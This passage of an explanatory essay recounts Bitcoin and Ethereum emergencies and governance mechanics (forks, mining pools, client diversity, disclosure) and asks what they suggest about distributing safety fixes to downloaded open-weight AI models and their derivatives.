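# What Bitcoin and Ethereum governance crises show about coordinating safety fixes without a center

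## Who can change a blockchain, and who can change a released AI model

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers store in identical copies and extend in batches called blocks. The two best known are Bitcoin, which began in 2009, and Ethereum, which began in 2015. Each has its own currency, and no company operates either one. Strangers around the world run the software on their own machines, and only they can update those machines when someone finds a serious flaw. The developers have no formal power beyond publishing a corrected version and asking everyone to install it.

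A developer who publishes an AI model for anyone to download is in much the same position. Other people have copies on their own computers, many of the copies have been altered, and a fix reaches only those who choose to install it. The people who run Bitcoin and Ethereum have still repaired dangerous flaws, sometimes within hours. Whether their methods would help with AI models depends a good deal on why strangers install a fix.

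### What each participant can do, and refuse to do

A node is a computer that checks every block and transaction against the network's consensus rules and discards any that break them. These rules determine which blocks are valid. The software a node runs is called a client. Most Bitcoin nodes run the same client, Bitcoin Core. Ethereum has several, including Geth and Besu, maintained by separate teams.

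Each node's owner chooses which client and version to run, and when, if ever, to upgrade. Bitnodes' *Network Snapshot* (2026) lists 25,191 Bitcoin nodes reachable over the internet on 23 February. The most common version, Bitcoin Core 30.0, ran on only 15% of them, and almost 6% still ran version 26.0, which dates from 2023. In *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus*, Ren Crypto Fish, Lee and Alden estimate that the median time for a Bitcoin node to upgrade is about 40 weeks and increasing. No one is even responsible for counting the nodes. A single developer had run Bitnodes since 2013, and it went offline in May 2026 when its domain name expired, as Protos reported in *Bitcoin node counters go dark following Bitnodes expiry* (2026).

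In Bitcoin, miners add blocks by racing to solve a numerical puzzle that can only be solved by trial and error. The winner collects newly created coins plus fees. When there are two valid histories, Bitcoin nodes follow the one with more computing work behind it. Ethereum has replaced miners with validators, who lock up coins as a deposit to propose and vote on blocks. A miner or validator can leave out a transaction or refuse to build on someone else's block, but can't make a node accept a block that breaks the node's own rules.

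Most Bitcoin miners join a pool, which assembles the blocks and shares out the income, so only a handful of pools choose which rules the mining side follows. The three largest, Foundry USA, AntPool and F2Pool, account for about 64% of blocks, according to Hashrate Index's *Top Bitcoin Mining Pools* (2026). This keeps the list of people to call in an emergency short. But the pools' power is less secure than it looks, because a miner who notices and dislikes a pool's choice can easily move to another.

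Developers can decline to write a change or to include it in a release. Few people will switch to an unfamiliar client to get a change they want, so Ren Crypto Fish and colleagues say the maintainers of Bitcoin Core have something close to a veto. But the maintainers can't impose a change, because the rest of the network would not run a version it disliked.

Exchanges, the businesses where people buy and sell coins, also run nodes, and theirs have more influence than a hobbyist's because miners struggle to sell coins from blocks that the big exchanges reject. If the blockchain splits in two, the exchanges also decide which branch keeps the name and ticker symbol, and whether to open a market in the other. Customers have little say in this. Coinbase's user agreement disclaims any duty to support a new branch, and the prospectus of BlackRock's Bitcoin fund lets its sponsor choose which network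 counts as Bitcoin.

Much of this power goes unused at any given time. According to Ren Crypto Fish and colleagues, most participants are indifferent to a proposed change or have never heard of it.

### Soft forks, hard forks and chain splits

How many of these people must adopt a fix depends on whether it tightens or loosens the rules. Suppose the rules cap a block at 1 megabyte. Learn Me Bitcoin's *Soft Fork* describes lowering the cap to half a megabyte. Every block that meets the new limit also meets the old one, so nodes that haven't upgraded still accept new blocks. A change like this, which only tightens the rules, is called a soft fork. If most of the mining power enforces the lower cap, the chain of small blocks outgrows any rival and all nodes end up on it, upgraded or not.

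If most miners ignore the new cap and keep making larger blocks, old nodes will follow their chain while upgraded nodes reject it. This is a chain split, in which two groups of nodes follow different histories. The split ends if the small-block chain later overtakes the other, because old nodes also accept small blocks and will switch to it. Anyone who took a payment recorded only in the abandoned blocks may then lose it.

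Now raise the cap instead, from 1 megabyte to 10, as in Learn Me Bitcoin's *Hard Fork*. An old node rejects the first 10-megabyte block and everything built on top of it, however much work that represents. A change like this, which allows what was invalid before, is a hard fork, and every node must upgrade to follow it. With a majority of miners behind it, the chain splits and stays split for as long as anyone keeps mining the old way. Without a majority it fizzles, because upgraded nodes still accept small blocks and fall back onto the longer old chain. (A hard fork that also outlaws the old blocks loses this fallback, and the split is then permanent unless one side gives up.)

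This asymmetry helps with repairs. If a flaw lets in blocks that should be invalid, the fix is to tighten the rules, and a majority of miners can do that even for people who do nothing. Other fixes don't change the consensus rules. If a malformed message can crash a node, the owner can install a patch and be safe whatever anyone else does, but everyone who hasn't installed it stays exposed.

Splits also happen by accident, when one client, or one version of a client, accepts a block that another rejects. Timón (2015), in *Motivation and deployment of consensus rule changes ([soft/hard]forks)*, considered rewriting Bitcoin's rule-checking code very risky for this reason: the rules are whatever the majority's software does, including its bugs, regardless of any written specification. Ethereum's developers accepted this risk and chose to have several clients. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder,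 traces that choice to the failures he saw in Bitcoin's reliance on a single team in his 2024 essay *Some reflections on the Bitcoin block size war*. A bug in a network's only client hits every node at once, while a bug in one of several clients hits only the nodes running it, which may then split from the rest.

A code fork is a separate project that starts from a copy of another project's source code. Anyone can start one without permission, and it doesn't have to split a chain. Bitcoin Knots, a code fork of Bitcoin Core, ran on at least 2,400 of the nodes in the February snapshot. Other projects have copied Bitcoin's code to launch their own currencies, with histories that are separate from Bitcoin's starting at the first block.

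### Upgrading as a coordination game

Miners earn the coin of the chain they work on, which is close to worthless if exchanges and users treat another chain as the real one. So when miners decide whether to install an upgrade, they have to consider what others will install, and that may matter more to them than whether the upgrade is any good.

The economists Biais, Bisière and colleagues, in *Blockchains, coordination and forks*, put numbers on this with an imaginary network of six miners facing a hard fork. A block reward is worth 1 if five or six miners work on the chain that holds it, 3/4 if four do, 1/2 for three and 1/4 for two. On a chain with a single miner it is worth nothing. The upgrade can also carry a private benefit, which multiplies the reward. Take a fix that makes each reward 20% more valuable. One miner's payoff per block then looks like this:

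| | The other five keep the old rules | The other five upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| **This miner keeps the old rules** | 1 | 0 |
| **This miner upgrades** | 0 | 1.2 |

There are two stable outcomes, one where every miner upgrades and one where none does, because a miner who departs from either alone earns nothing. Biais and colleagues show that both remain stable however large the benefit of upgrading is. Even if the fix raised the reward to a hundred times its ordinary value, the first miner to install it would earn nothing if no one followed.

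A dangerous flaw lowers the payoff in the top left corner, where every miner stays on the old chain. If an attacker can create coins at will, rewards on that chain may soon be worth 0.1 instead of 1. Staying is still stable in theory, because a miner who switches alone gets 0. But every miner would now much prefer that they all switch, and they only need a reason to believe that the others will.

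In the essays collected in *Proof of Stake*, Buterin treats governance as mostly a matter of supplying that reason. He compares governing institutions to flags that mean "go" or "stop". People obey a flag because they expect everyone else to, so it needs no further authority. An announcement by the main developers can serve as a flag, as can a published road map, a vote of coin holders or a long-standing norm. In *Reflections Upon Bitcoin's Block Size Debate*, Lopp similarly describes Bitcoin Core as the point on which people's expectations settle, though critics take it for an organisation in control. Miners have their own flag, a mark they put in their blocks to signal readiness for a rule change. Recent soft forks have taken effect only after 90 or 95% of blocks in a set period carried the mark. This flag is imperfect because a pool can set the mark without having installed the new software.

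The payoffs alone don't determine which stable outcome the miners reach, so predicting it requires both the payoffs and the flags. If the network is visibly broken and one version is the obvious remedy, the miners should converge fast without anyone forcing them. If two remedies each have respected backers, the most likely result is deadlock, which in practice keeps the old rules.

The other possibility is a lasting split. In the six-miner example, suppose two miners move to the new rules and four stay. A block on the old chain is worth 3/4, while a block on the new chain is worth 1/4 times a multiple that reflects each miner's private benefit from the new rules. The two have no reason to go back only if that multiple is at least three for them, and the four have no reason to follow as long as it is three or less for them. A lasting split therefore needs a group that strongly prefers its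 own version and has more than one miner, because a chain with one miner is worth nothing.

A split becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts. Suppose one of those two miners has earned ten blocks on the new chain, worth 7.5 in all at a multiple of three. If that miner returns to the old chain, only the partner remains on the new one, and the ten blocks become worthless. Each further block the miner earns there increases the loss from leaving, even if whatever first drew the miner to the new chain has faded. An accidental split is therefore much easier to repair in its first hours than in its second month.

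Some of these splits leave everyone worse off. *Blockchain upgrades as a coordination game*, by Hurder and her team, uses a similar model, in which users value both the rules they prefer and sharing a chain with other users. When a proposed change is tiny, nobody cares enough to leave, and when it is huge, splitting may be best for everyone. For some changes in between, users split, regret it and cannot reunite. The paper also compares majority voting with quadratic voting, which lets a passionate minority outweigh an indifferent majority. Regretted splits still occurred under both, though in different places.

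These models are deliberately simple. They use the number of miners as a proxy for a coin's value, though exchanges and investors largely set that value. They also assume that every miner has perfect information. *The Blockchain Folk Theorem* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2019), a fuller treatment, adds that delays in the spread of information can also cause splits. The simpler models also leave out who is entitled to raise a flag, which people fought over bitterly in the block size war, Bitcoin's dispute of 2015 to 2017 over that 1-megabyte cap. The basic mechanism still seems sound, because it assumes only that a coin is worth more on the chain that others accept.

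Arruñada and Garicano (2018), in *Blockchain*, argue that the freedom to split protects members from exploitation but also makes it harder for them to adapt together. Buterin worries that if a community can agree on an emergency fix within days, its miners can also agree on an attack, and that it's hard to encourage the first kind of coordination without making the second easier.

### Models that anyone can download

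A trained AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program to run them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Modified versions are called derivatives. People make them by training the model further on their own data, merging the weights of two models, or compressing the file to fit a smaller machine. People share some changes as an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that alters the model's behaviour when attached and can be removed later. Websites called model hubs, the best known of which is Hugging Face, host all of these for download.

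The developer can publish a corrected model and take down the old one, and a hub can stop hosting a file, but neither step changes the copies already on other people's disks. Whoever made a derivative must decide whether to rebuild it from the corrected version or apply another repair, if one exists for that kind of flaw. The people who run the derivative may never have heard of the original developer. So far, a model owner seems as free as a node owner to keep running the old version.

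To clarify what people mean by "decentralised", Buterin proposed asking whether a system cut in half, providers and users alike, would keep working as two independent units. The English language and the file-sharing system BitTorrent pass this test. A blockchain fails because its purpose is to keep a single agreed record. Downloaded AI models pass easily, because changing a copy in Oslo doesn't affect the answers from a copy in Lagos.

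For a person who runs such a copy, the flawed model is worth, say, 1 whether everybody else fixes theirs or nobody does. Installing the fix might raise that to 1.2 if the flaw hurts the owner, or lower it to 0.9 if the flaw mostly hurts other people and the owner has to spend a weekend retesting. Either way, the owner's payoff doesn't depend on what the others do, so a flag that everyone else follows gives the owner no added reason to install the fix.

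The first person to fix a released AI model loses nothing by being first, whereas the first miner to upgrade risks earning nothing. People who disagree about a fix to a model can each run the version they prefer, which Buterin notes is much harder on a blockchain, where everyone shares one record.

People who refuse a fix can do more harm with an AI model than with a blockchain. After a successful hard fork, someone who keeps the old rules has a chain that only other holdouts value, and can cheat only them on it. An old copy of a model works as well as it ever did. If the flaw is that the model gives dangerous help to anyone who phrases the request cleverly, the people most eager to keep the unfixed copy are those the fix is meant to stop, so fixing 99% of copies may achieve little. If the flaw harms whoever runs the model, each fixed copy helps, even if others stay unfixed.

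Much of the repair work on a blockchain happens outside the coordination game. Before any miner chooses a chain, someone has to find the flaw, work out whom to tell, keep it quiet and write the patch. If a bad message can crash a node, the node's owner installs the patch for self-protection. A currency that started as a code fork of Bitcoin shares Bitcoin's bugs but not its chain. Its users gain nothing from keeping in step with Bitcoin's users, and in that respect they resemble the users of a derivative model. It remains to be settled, case by case, which parts of a blockchain repair work only because everyone's money sits on one shared record, and which would work as well for model files, whose users share no such record.

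## Emergency repairs after a chain has failed or split

Once a flaw has publicly broken a blockchain, nobody needs to keep it secret, and most of the repair takes place in chat rooms and forums that anyone can read years later. Good records exist for three such emergencies in Bitcoin (August 2010, March 2013 and July 2015) and one in Ethereum (December 2025). Each time, a few people worked out what was wrong and what to do. The emergencies differed in how many other people then had to act and in what happened to those who did nothing.

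### August 2010: coins from an arithmetic error

Bitcoin's rules provide for at most 21 million coins. On 15 August 2010, a single transaction in block 74,638 created more than 184 billion, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident*. The software stored amounts in a format whose largest value was about 92.2 billion coins, and any sum above that wrapped round to a negative number. Someone wrote a transaction with two payments, each just under the limit, and the software read their sum as roughly minus 0.01 coins. The transaction therefore passed the software's checks that neither payment was negative and that the total did not exceed the half coin the sender was spending.

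Jeff Garzik, a developer, spotted the strange block and posted a warning on the Bitcoin forum at 18:08 UTC. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, then took over and asked miners to stop mining in a post titled *Re: overflow bug SERIOUS*. The network would have to build a new branch that excluded the bad block, and this branch would overtake the old one sooner if miners added fewer blocks to the old one.

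The patch rejected any payment above 21 million coins and any transaction whose payments added up to more than that. This was a soft fork, so if a majority of mining power adopted it, nodes running the old software would follow the patched chain too. Nakamoto released it at 23:48, 5 hours and 40 minutes after Garzik's warning, according to the timestamps in *The day 184 billion BTC was minted*, a reconstruction by the anonymous archive Bitcoin Institute.

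Nakamoto told users to install the patch by shutting the program down, replacing their stored copy of the chain with a clean one from a forum member called knightmb, upgrading, and downloading the rest of the chain again. Code that discarded the bad blocks automatically came a day later because Nakamoto had not felt able to write it both quickly and carefully on the first day. Despite the manual steps, more than half of the nodes connected to Nakamoto's had upgraded two to three hours after the patch was released.

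The new branch passed the old one at block 74,691, about 15 hours after the trouble began. Nakamoto told users that from then on they could simply upgrade and their software would discard the bad blocks. Old nodes also followed the good chain, but they still held the bad transaction in memory and kept trying to put it into new blocks. Upgraded nodes rejected those blocks, so miners who hadn't upgraded kept wasting work.

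Miners on the abandoned branch lost their rewards. People who had taken payments that evening also had reason to worry, because Nakamoto had warned them not to trust any transaction made after 17:05 until the network recovered.

Bitcoin Institute counts only three people in the response: Garzik, Nakamoto, and Gavin Andresen, another developer, who built and tested his own patch in parallel. Nobody had to approve the release. The archive concludes that central authority rescued a system that Nakamoto had designed to work without it, and that such a fast response became impossible once many people reviewed each change. (When developers learned of a comparable flaw in 2018, they fixed it quietly before anyone exploited it.) The point about central authority seems fair, but the one about speed is doubtful. In March 2013, after Nakamoto had left the project, the remaining developers settled on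 a remedy in about 40 minutes, though it helped that they needed no new code.

### March 2013: two versions, two chains

Version 0.8 of the Bitcoin software, released on 20 February 2013, introduced a faster database, according to BitMEX's *A complete history of Bitcoin's consensus forks*. The old database locked each item while changing it, and Bitcoin's settings allowed 10,000 locks at once. Vitalik Buterin's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork* (Bitcoin Magazine, 2013), written a day after the fork, explains that each transaction a block affected needed two locks, so a block that affected more than 5,000 transactions would exceed the limit. On 11 March, such a block appeared at height 225,430. Nodes on version 0.8 accepted it, but many older nodes could not process it and rejected it, so the chain split.

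*March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* (Andresen, 2013), the official account, also known as BIP 50, describes the lock limit as an accidental consensus rule. The rule was inconsistent because the number of locks depended on how each node's database was laid out on disk. In theory, two nodes running the same version could have disagreed. The developers had run maximum-size blocks through a test network without trouble, but no one had considered that a smaller block might need more locks.

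The developers dealt with the split in a public chat channel. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, later annotated the log in Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork*. The first reports came from a miner and a Dutch exchange operator, and everyone took them for local faults. Around 23:00 UTC, several public chain-tracking websites also began to behave oddly, and at 23:06 a developer named Luke Dashjr suggested that an accidental hard fork had occurred. Five minutes later, the head of Mt. Gox, then a major exchange, stopped taking in new blocks. By 23:13, Dashjr was trying to reach the operators of the mining pools.

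The developers had to get everyone onto one chain, and the newer version looked like the natural choice because its chain was longer and had about 60% of the mining power. Old clients were already showing a warning that they might need to upgrade. Pieter Wuille, another developer, emailed the developers' list at 23:18 to recommend upgrading, and no one corrected the email for 45 minutes. Andresen, the lead developer, argued that the majority of mining power was supposed to win.

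Dashjr saw that this was wrong because both versions accepted the blocks on the 0.7 chain, whereas only version 0.8 accepted the blocks on the other. If miners all moved to 0.8, every merchant and user with an older client would be stuck on the abandoned chain until they upgraded, and Wuille soon agreed that nobody could get every Bitcoin user to do that overnight. If a majority of miners went back to 0.7, its chain would overtake the other, and the 0.8 nodes would switch to it automatically. Returning to the old version therefore worked like a soft fork, for the same reason as the 2010 patch. Andresen agreed at 23:45, 23 minutes after Dashjr raised the point.

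A single mining pool could restore the old chain's majority. Michael Marsee, who ran BTC Guild, happened to be in the channel and offered at 23:43 to do so by himself. Narayanan puts BTC Guild at 20 to 30% of all mining power and the 0.8 side at about two-thirds. Even if BTC Guild had only 20%, switching it to the old chain would cut the 0.8 chain's share from 67% to 47%.

In the coordination game, a miner who switches chains alone earns nothing. A pool large enough to tip the majority avoids that risk because its own switch decides which chain wins. Narayanan suspects that thousands of small miners would each have waited for the others to switch first. Meanwhile, more owners of old clients would have followed the on-screen warning to upgrade, and after a few hours no single pool could have tipped the majority back.

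Marsee gave up the blocks BTC Guild had found on the 0.8 chain since the split. Each carried 25 new coins, worth about $1,100, and he complained in the channel about how much money version 0.8 had already cost him that day. Miners on that chain lost 24 blocks in total, or roughly $26,000 in rewards, by Bitcoin Magazine's count. Narayanan points out that self-interest could have led Marsee to the same decision. If the old chain was going to win anyway, each further hour on the new one would only have added to the loss.

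A second pool, Slush, went back to 0.7. Others were harder to organise because one operator had to take children to school and another was about to board a plane. At 00:07 Andresen used a key held by a few developers to send every node an alert telling miners to stop using version 0.8. At 00:29 Wuille posted instructions for miners and merchants on the forum, and mentioned that BTC Guild was already switching, so readers could tell which chain would win.

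The 0.8 chain's lead still grew to 13 blocks before it began to shrink. The old chain caught up at 06:19, about six and a half hours after the decision. During the split, one customer spent the same coins twice, costing the payment company OKPay $10,000. The customer was testing whether this could work and published the details. Bitcoin's price fell by about a quarter but soon recovered most of the loss.

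Getting everyone onto sound software took much longer. The developers released version 0.8.1, which rejected blocks that needed too many locks and did so for two months. They also released a patch that raised the lock limit in older versions, and sent repeated alerts to people who had installed neither. On 16 August 2013, five months after the split, the network accepted a block that unpatched nodes could not process, and those nodes permanently dropped off the network. The developers also reviewed who held the alert keys and whether the holders covered enough time zones, and began sending weekly test alerts on a separate network.

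### Whether the developers decided or only asked

Narayanan thinks that night shows Bitcoin needs strong leadership, especially when the code itself fails, and that its supporters should accept this. The software was prompting people to upgrade, and the split would have widened if they had all acted on their own. It closed because a few trusted developers met in one place, could warn every node, and could talk to a pool large enough to decide which branch won.

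None of those developers could make anyone downgrade, though. Their alert only displayed a message. Marsee controlled what software BTC Guild's servers ran, and a reader who commented on Narayanan's article found a line in the log from 23:31, 12 minutes before Marsee made his offer, in which he was already working on the change. But he still asked the developers to confirm it before he went through with it.

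The reasons the developers gave one another in the log were about which blocks old clients would accept. The same reader noticed that Dashjr had asked at 23:07 which side Mt. Gox was on, and interpreted the whole episode as miners switching sides for financial reasons. Money may have influenced some of them.

Buterin replied differently in the Bitcoin Magazine article, arguing that pools keep their power only while miners choose to stay. His example was Deepbit, a pool that miners left in large numbers in 2011 whenever it passed half of the network's power. He also thought Bitcoin would have survived if the developers had done nothing, because the 0.8 chain would have won and users of older versions would have had to upgrade. Narayanan disagrees. Because many miners leave their machines unattended, he thinks the split would have lasted for days, long enough for thieves to make double spending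 routine. Some miners might even have stayed on the smaller chain permanently to avoid losing a week's income.

There is no way to test this, but both men describe a situation in which nearly everyone cared far more about having one chain than about which one it was. In those conditions a credible recommendation is enough, and the developers could offer one because people trusted their technical judgement. Their influence did not extend to questions on which members of the community wanted different things. As Narayanan wrote in 2015, the same community was failing to agree on the size of blocks.

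### July 2015: miners who skipped the checking

In 2015 Bitcoin's developers introduced BIP 66, a soft fork that required digital signatures to follow a stricter format. The rule would take full effect once miners had signalled for it in 950 of the last 1,000 blocks, which happened early on 4 July. Soon afterwards BTC Nuggets, a small pool that hadn't upgraded, produced a block in the old format. The developers had expected this and thought it harmless, because the 95% of miners who had signalled for the new rule should have ignored the block.

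Instead, two large pools built on the invalid block. Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks* lists four more blocks from F2Pool and one from AntPool, all empty. The invalid chain lasted from 02:10 to 03:50 UTC. In the developers' mailing list thread *Fork of invalid blocks due to BIP66 violations*, a user called Raystonn (2015) asked at 03:11 why most of the mining power seemed to be breaking the new rule. Six minutes later, Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin Core developer, explained that close to half of the network's miners weren't checking the blocks they built on.

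The miners had a financial reason to build on blocks they had not fully checked. A miner often receives a block's header, a short summary, some seconds before the full block has arrived and passed its checks. Mining on top of the header immediately gains those seconds, and Peter Todd, another developer, explained on the list that this made a real difference to a business with thin margins. The miners had written their own patches to do it. The risk was usually worth taking because invalid blocks are rare.

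Tier Nolan, a contributor to the list, was shocked that the miners had left out a simple safeguard, which was to stop building on an unchecked header if the full block hadn't passed validation within 20 or 30 seconds. They could have rejected this block from its header alone, because the header contained the old version number.

The developers could diagnose this fault but had nothing to patch in Bitcoin Core, whose current versions had rejected the invalid blocks all along. The flaw was in code that the pools had written for themselves. So the developers asked the pools to go back to fully checking blocks, and advised individual miners to move to a pool that did. On 5 July the chain split again, with three more invalid blocks. Several large miners had by then lost over $50,000 in income, yet eleven days after the first split bitcoin.org still carried a warning that a full resolution was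 not expected soon.

Users of lightweight wallets were also at risk. These wallets rely on miners to check the rules, so they could show a payment as confirmed when it was on the invalid chain. The website told these users to wait for 30 more blocks than usual, or about five hours. Todd was surprised to learn that bitcoinj, a software library for such wallets, did not check for the new rule. Another participant asked how the owner of an outdated wallet would find out that something was wrong, and nobody on the list had a good answer.

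Of the four emergencies, this one is most like a flaw in altered copies of an AI model. The original software was sound, but some of the people who ran it had modified it for speed and dropped a check in the process. The original developers couldn't repair code they hadn't written.

### December 2025: Prysm after the Fusaka upgrade

On Ethereum, one validator gets the chance to add a block in each 12-second slot, and validators vote on the chain in rounds of 32 slots, called epochs. Each node runs two programs: one that executes transactions, such as Geth or Besu, and one that handles voting, such as Prysm or Lighthouse.

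Shortly after the Fusaka upgrade, Prysm nodes became overloaded. Nodes that were out of sync with the network were sending votes that referred to a block in the previous epoch. To check each vote, Prysm rebuilt an earlier state of the chain, which takes a lot of computing. Some nodes attempted more than 700 of these rebuilds at once, according to Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems*, and became too slow to send their validators instructions.

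The trouble began at about 02:45 UTC on 4 December. Prysm's developers heard of it at 03:30 from other teams and from users whose nodes had gone down. At 04:20 they approved a workaround, which was to restart the program with an extra command-line option, and at 04:34 they announced it on Discord, X and other channels. The version people had already included the option, so nobody had to download anything.

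The instruction worked even though the developers had misunderstood their own option. They thought it disabled a faulty feature, but it enabled a new one that avoided the problem. They had left it off by default because the bug had not shown up in testing.

The share of validators whose votes arrived fell from about 97% to 77%. The Ethereum developers' *Post Fusaka issues summary* points out that the drop roughly matches the proportion of nodes that ran Prysm. Participation passed 90% again at 06:00 and 95% at 07:12. In the meantime, 248 of 1,344 blocks went missing, though people who only used Ethereum noticed little. Validators missed out on about 382 ether in rewards, which BeInCrypto's *Prysm Bug Cost Ethereum Validators Over $1 Million After Fusaka Upgrade* (2025) valued at more than $1 million.

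Prysm had failed in much the same way in May 2023, when a flood of old votes overwhelmed it and another client, Teku, on two consecutive days. Validator participation fell as low as 30.7%, though the network recovered both times before anyone intervened. Lighthouse handled the flood by discarding the problem votes. Prysm's developers conceded that this was the better choice in this case, but they had built Prysm to track many competing branches in case the chain ever split badly. In a real split, discarding votes as Lighthouse did could have done harm.

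### Several clients: smaller failures, more chances to disagree

The December failure was mild because most validators ran something other than Prysm. On Ethereum, a block becomes final once validators holding two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it. It can then no longer be undone without heavy losses for validators. If a client used by more than a third of the network stops working, the rest cannot reach two-thirds, and no new blocks become final until it recovers. A client used by more than two-thirds is far more dangerous, because if a bug made it accept an invalid block, that block could become final.

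To keep every voting client below a third, Ethereum needs at least four in serious use. It has more than four, but users aren't spread evenly among them. By 12 December 2025, a week after the failure, Lighthouse may have had more than 56% of the network. Prysm's developers attributed this share to the incident and called it dangerously close to the upper threshold. If owners respond to each failure by moving to the most popular alternative, they make the next failure worse.

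Bitcoin's developers have argued since the early years over whether the network should run several independent versions of its software. After a researcher privately reported a bug that could have stopped most of the network's nodes, Andresen (2012) wrote on the forum that such bugs made several versions seem a good idea. In Bitcoin Magazine, Buterin imagined the 2013 split with five equally popular clients. He argued that one client would have split off with a fifth of the miners, and its chain would have been too weak to fool many merchants. He admitted that there might be more such accidents, but each would be smaller.

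Nakamoto, and later Timón, thought that rewriting Bitcoin's software carried too great a risk of splitting the chain. Ethereum's history is evidence of that risk. In *The Block Mined In January, 584942419325*, the security researcher samczsun describes a bug in Geth's checks on leftover blocks. An attacker could have made a block that exploited the bug and separated Geth's nodes from those of a rival client, Parity. Other Geth bugs did split the chain in 2020 and 2021. After the Fusaka upgrade, a few nodes running an unusual build of the Nethermind client wrongly reported a block as invalid.

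Relying on one client doesn't remove the risk of a split either. The 2013 split was between two versions of the same program, and the miners in the 2015 split had modified it themselves. Since people never all run identical software, the case for several clients seems stronger, as long as none has a large share, because a disagreement between two clients of equal size would split the network in half.

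The trade-off is easier for AI models. Derivatives of an open-weight model mostly inherit its parameters, so a flaw in the original may be present in thousands of them, much like a bug in a network where everyone runs the same client. People who spread their work across models from several developers reduce that exposure without risking a split.

### Where the time went

In three of the four cases, somebody found the cause, or at least a working remedy, within about an hour of the first warning. The exception was 2010, when Nakamoto had to write and release new software. The rest of the time was spent waiting for people to act and for one chain to overtake another.

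| Emergency | First warning to usable remedy | Remedy to recovery | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | 5 hours 40 minutes | about 9 hours | miners with most of the computing power |
| March 2013 | about 40 minutes | about 6½ hours | two large pools |
| July 2015 | 6 minutes, for the diagnosis alone | still incomplete after 11 days | every pool that had skipped its checks |
| December 2025 | about 1 hour | about 2½ hours | owners of Prysm nodes, about a fifth of the network |

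The two quickest full recoveries used software that people already had, an older version in 2013 and a dormant option in 2025. AI developers could easily do the same by keeping the previous model available or shipping a safer setting with the new one. Users would then have something to fall back on before a proper fix exists.

In 2010 and 2013, once most of the mining power had moved to the good chain, other nodes followed automatically, even if their owners were asleep. No such rule moves a neglected copy of a model to the repaired version. The Prysm repair is a closer guide because each owner had to restart a machine personally. But those owners were losing money every minute, and many had software watching for this kind of problem. The owner of a model whose flaw harms only other people has no such loss or alert to prompt a repair.

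### How few people have to be reached

The calls that ended the 2013 split were possible because a few pools and large miners had over 70% of Bitcoin's mining power. Mining power is still similarly concentrated. The three largest pools had about 64% between them in Hashrate Index's 2026 figures, and *Mining Pool Centralization* (Basis Desk, 2026), published in late November, puts the small group that includes those three at more than half. There may soon be fewer people to call, as *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns* (Brooks, 2026) reported that the exchange Binance would close its pool in November, which would push its miners towards the larger ones.

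Having so few pools makes a repair easier to organise, but it also makes each pool's mistakes more harmful. In July 2015, F2Pool and AntPool mined all five blocks that extended the first invalid one. If there had been hundreds of small pools instead, some would probably have skipped the checks too, but a great many would have had to do so to extend the invalid chain that far.

The number of validators on Ethereum is a poor guide to the number of people involved, because one company can run thousands. In autumn 2026, the wallet provider MetaMask began to withdraw thousands of validators after their rewards went to an unexpected address. *MetaMask Starts Ethereum Validator Exits After Staking Incident* (Jones, 2026) presents the withdrawal as a sign of how concentrated these operators are. In an emergency, a client team would reach thousands of validators through a single contact at such a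 company, but a fault there could also take all of them offline.

Even fewer people write the fixes. In *Decentralized Crypto Governance?*, Fracassi, Khoja and Schär studied the formal proposals through which Ethereum changes its rules. Thousands of people discuss these proposals, but ten people proposed 68% of the core changes that Ethereum adopted. Within each client team, about ten people on average made 80% of the code changes. They found that this concentration was slowly falling.

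The figure for the client teams probably matters most in an emergency, because when one client fails, only a small group knows its code well enough to diagnose the fault. These people are also easy to find. Summarizing the same study in *Unveiling Ethereum's governance*, Koetter (2024) reports that 89% of contributors gave their full names, as did 79% of the most prolific client developers, although nothing required them to.

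Proposing a change does not ensure its adoption, however. The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit organisation that funds much of the development, was involved in more than 40% of core proposals, and according to Koetter these were no more likely to succeed than the rest. *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) examined how people made decisions on a single proposed Ethereum standard, ERC-8004. Anyone could take part, but a small group with the time and reputation to stay in the discussion judged whether a proposal was ready and which objections counted. Emergencies favour such people even more strongly, because a repair can't wait for anyone who is asleep or whom the others don't know.

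## Fixing a flaw before it is exploited: secrecy and disclosure

Fixing a flaw that nobody has exploited yet takes more care than fixing one that has already broken a chain. Developers have to publish a fix before node owners can install it, and because the clients are open source, anyone can compare the new code with the old. An attacker who works out why the code changed can then exploit the flaw on every node still running the old version.

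A company that runs its own servers can fix them all before it tells anyone about a flaw. In *Geth v1.9.17 Post Mortem*, Péter Szilágyi, the leader of the Geth team, writing as karalabe (2020), contrasted Ethereum with the big internet companies, which had repaired their servers against Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, before the public heard of it. Ethereum's node owners, he wrote, take weeks or months to install even an upgrade that has a fixed date.

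Developers have to choose how much to reveal, and when. They can release a silent patch, a security fix with no mention of what it fixes. They can announce a security release but hold back the details. Or they can disclose only the less serious part of a flaw, as Bitcoin Core's developers did in September 2018.

### September 2018: announcing half of a flaw

Every Bitcoin transaction lists the coins it spends, and a node must check that no coin appears in the list twice. Version 0.14.0 of Bitcoin Core, released in March 2017, skipped this check for newly received blocks because the developers thought it redundant. The change saved about 600 microseconds per block, according to Brave New Coin's *Crisis averted*.

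In the 0.14 versions, a later check still detected the problem and shut the program down, so a malicious block could crash a node. The developers rewrote that check for version 0.15.0, after which it confirmed only that a coin existed, no longer that it was unspent. From then until version 0.16.2, a miner could list a 10-coin payment twice in one transaction and pay out 20 coins, and nodes would accept the block. (They still crashed if the 10 coins came from a payment in the same block.) The flaw, listed as CVE-2018-17144 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, survived for 18 months.

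The person who found the flaw, known only as awemany, worked on Bitcoin Unlimited, a client for the rival currency Bitcoin Cash. Bitcoin Cash's software had inherited the same code. At 14:57 UTC on 17 September 2018, awemany emailed three Bitcoin Core developers and two developers of Bitcoin Cash clients.

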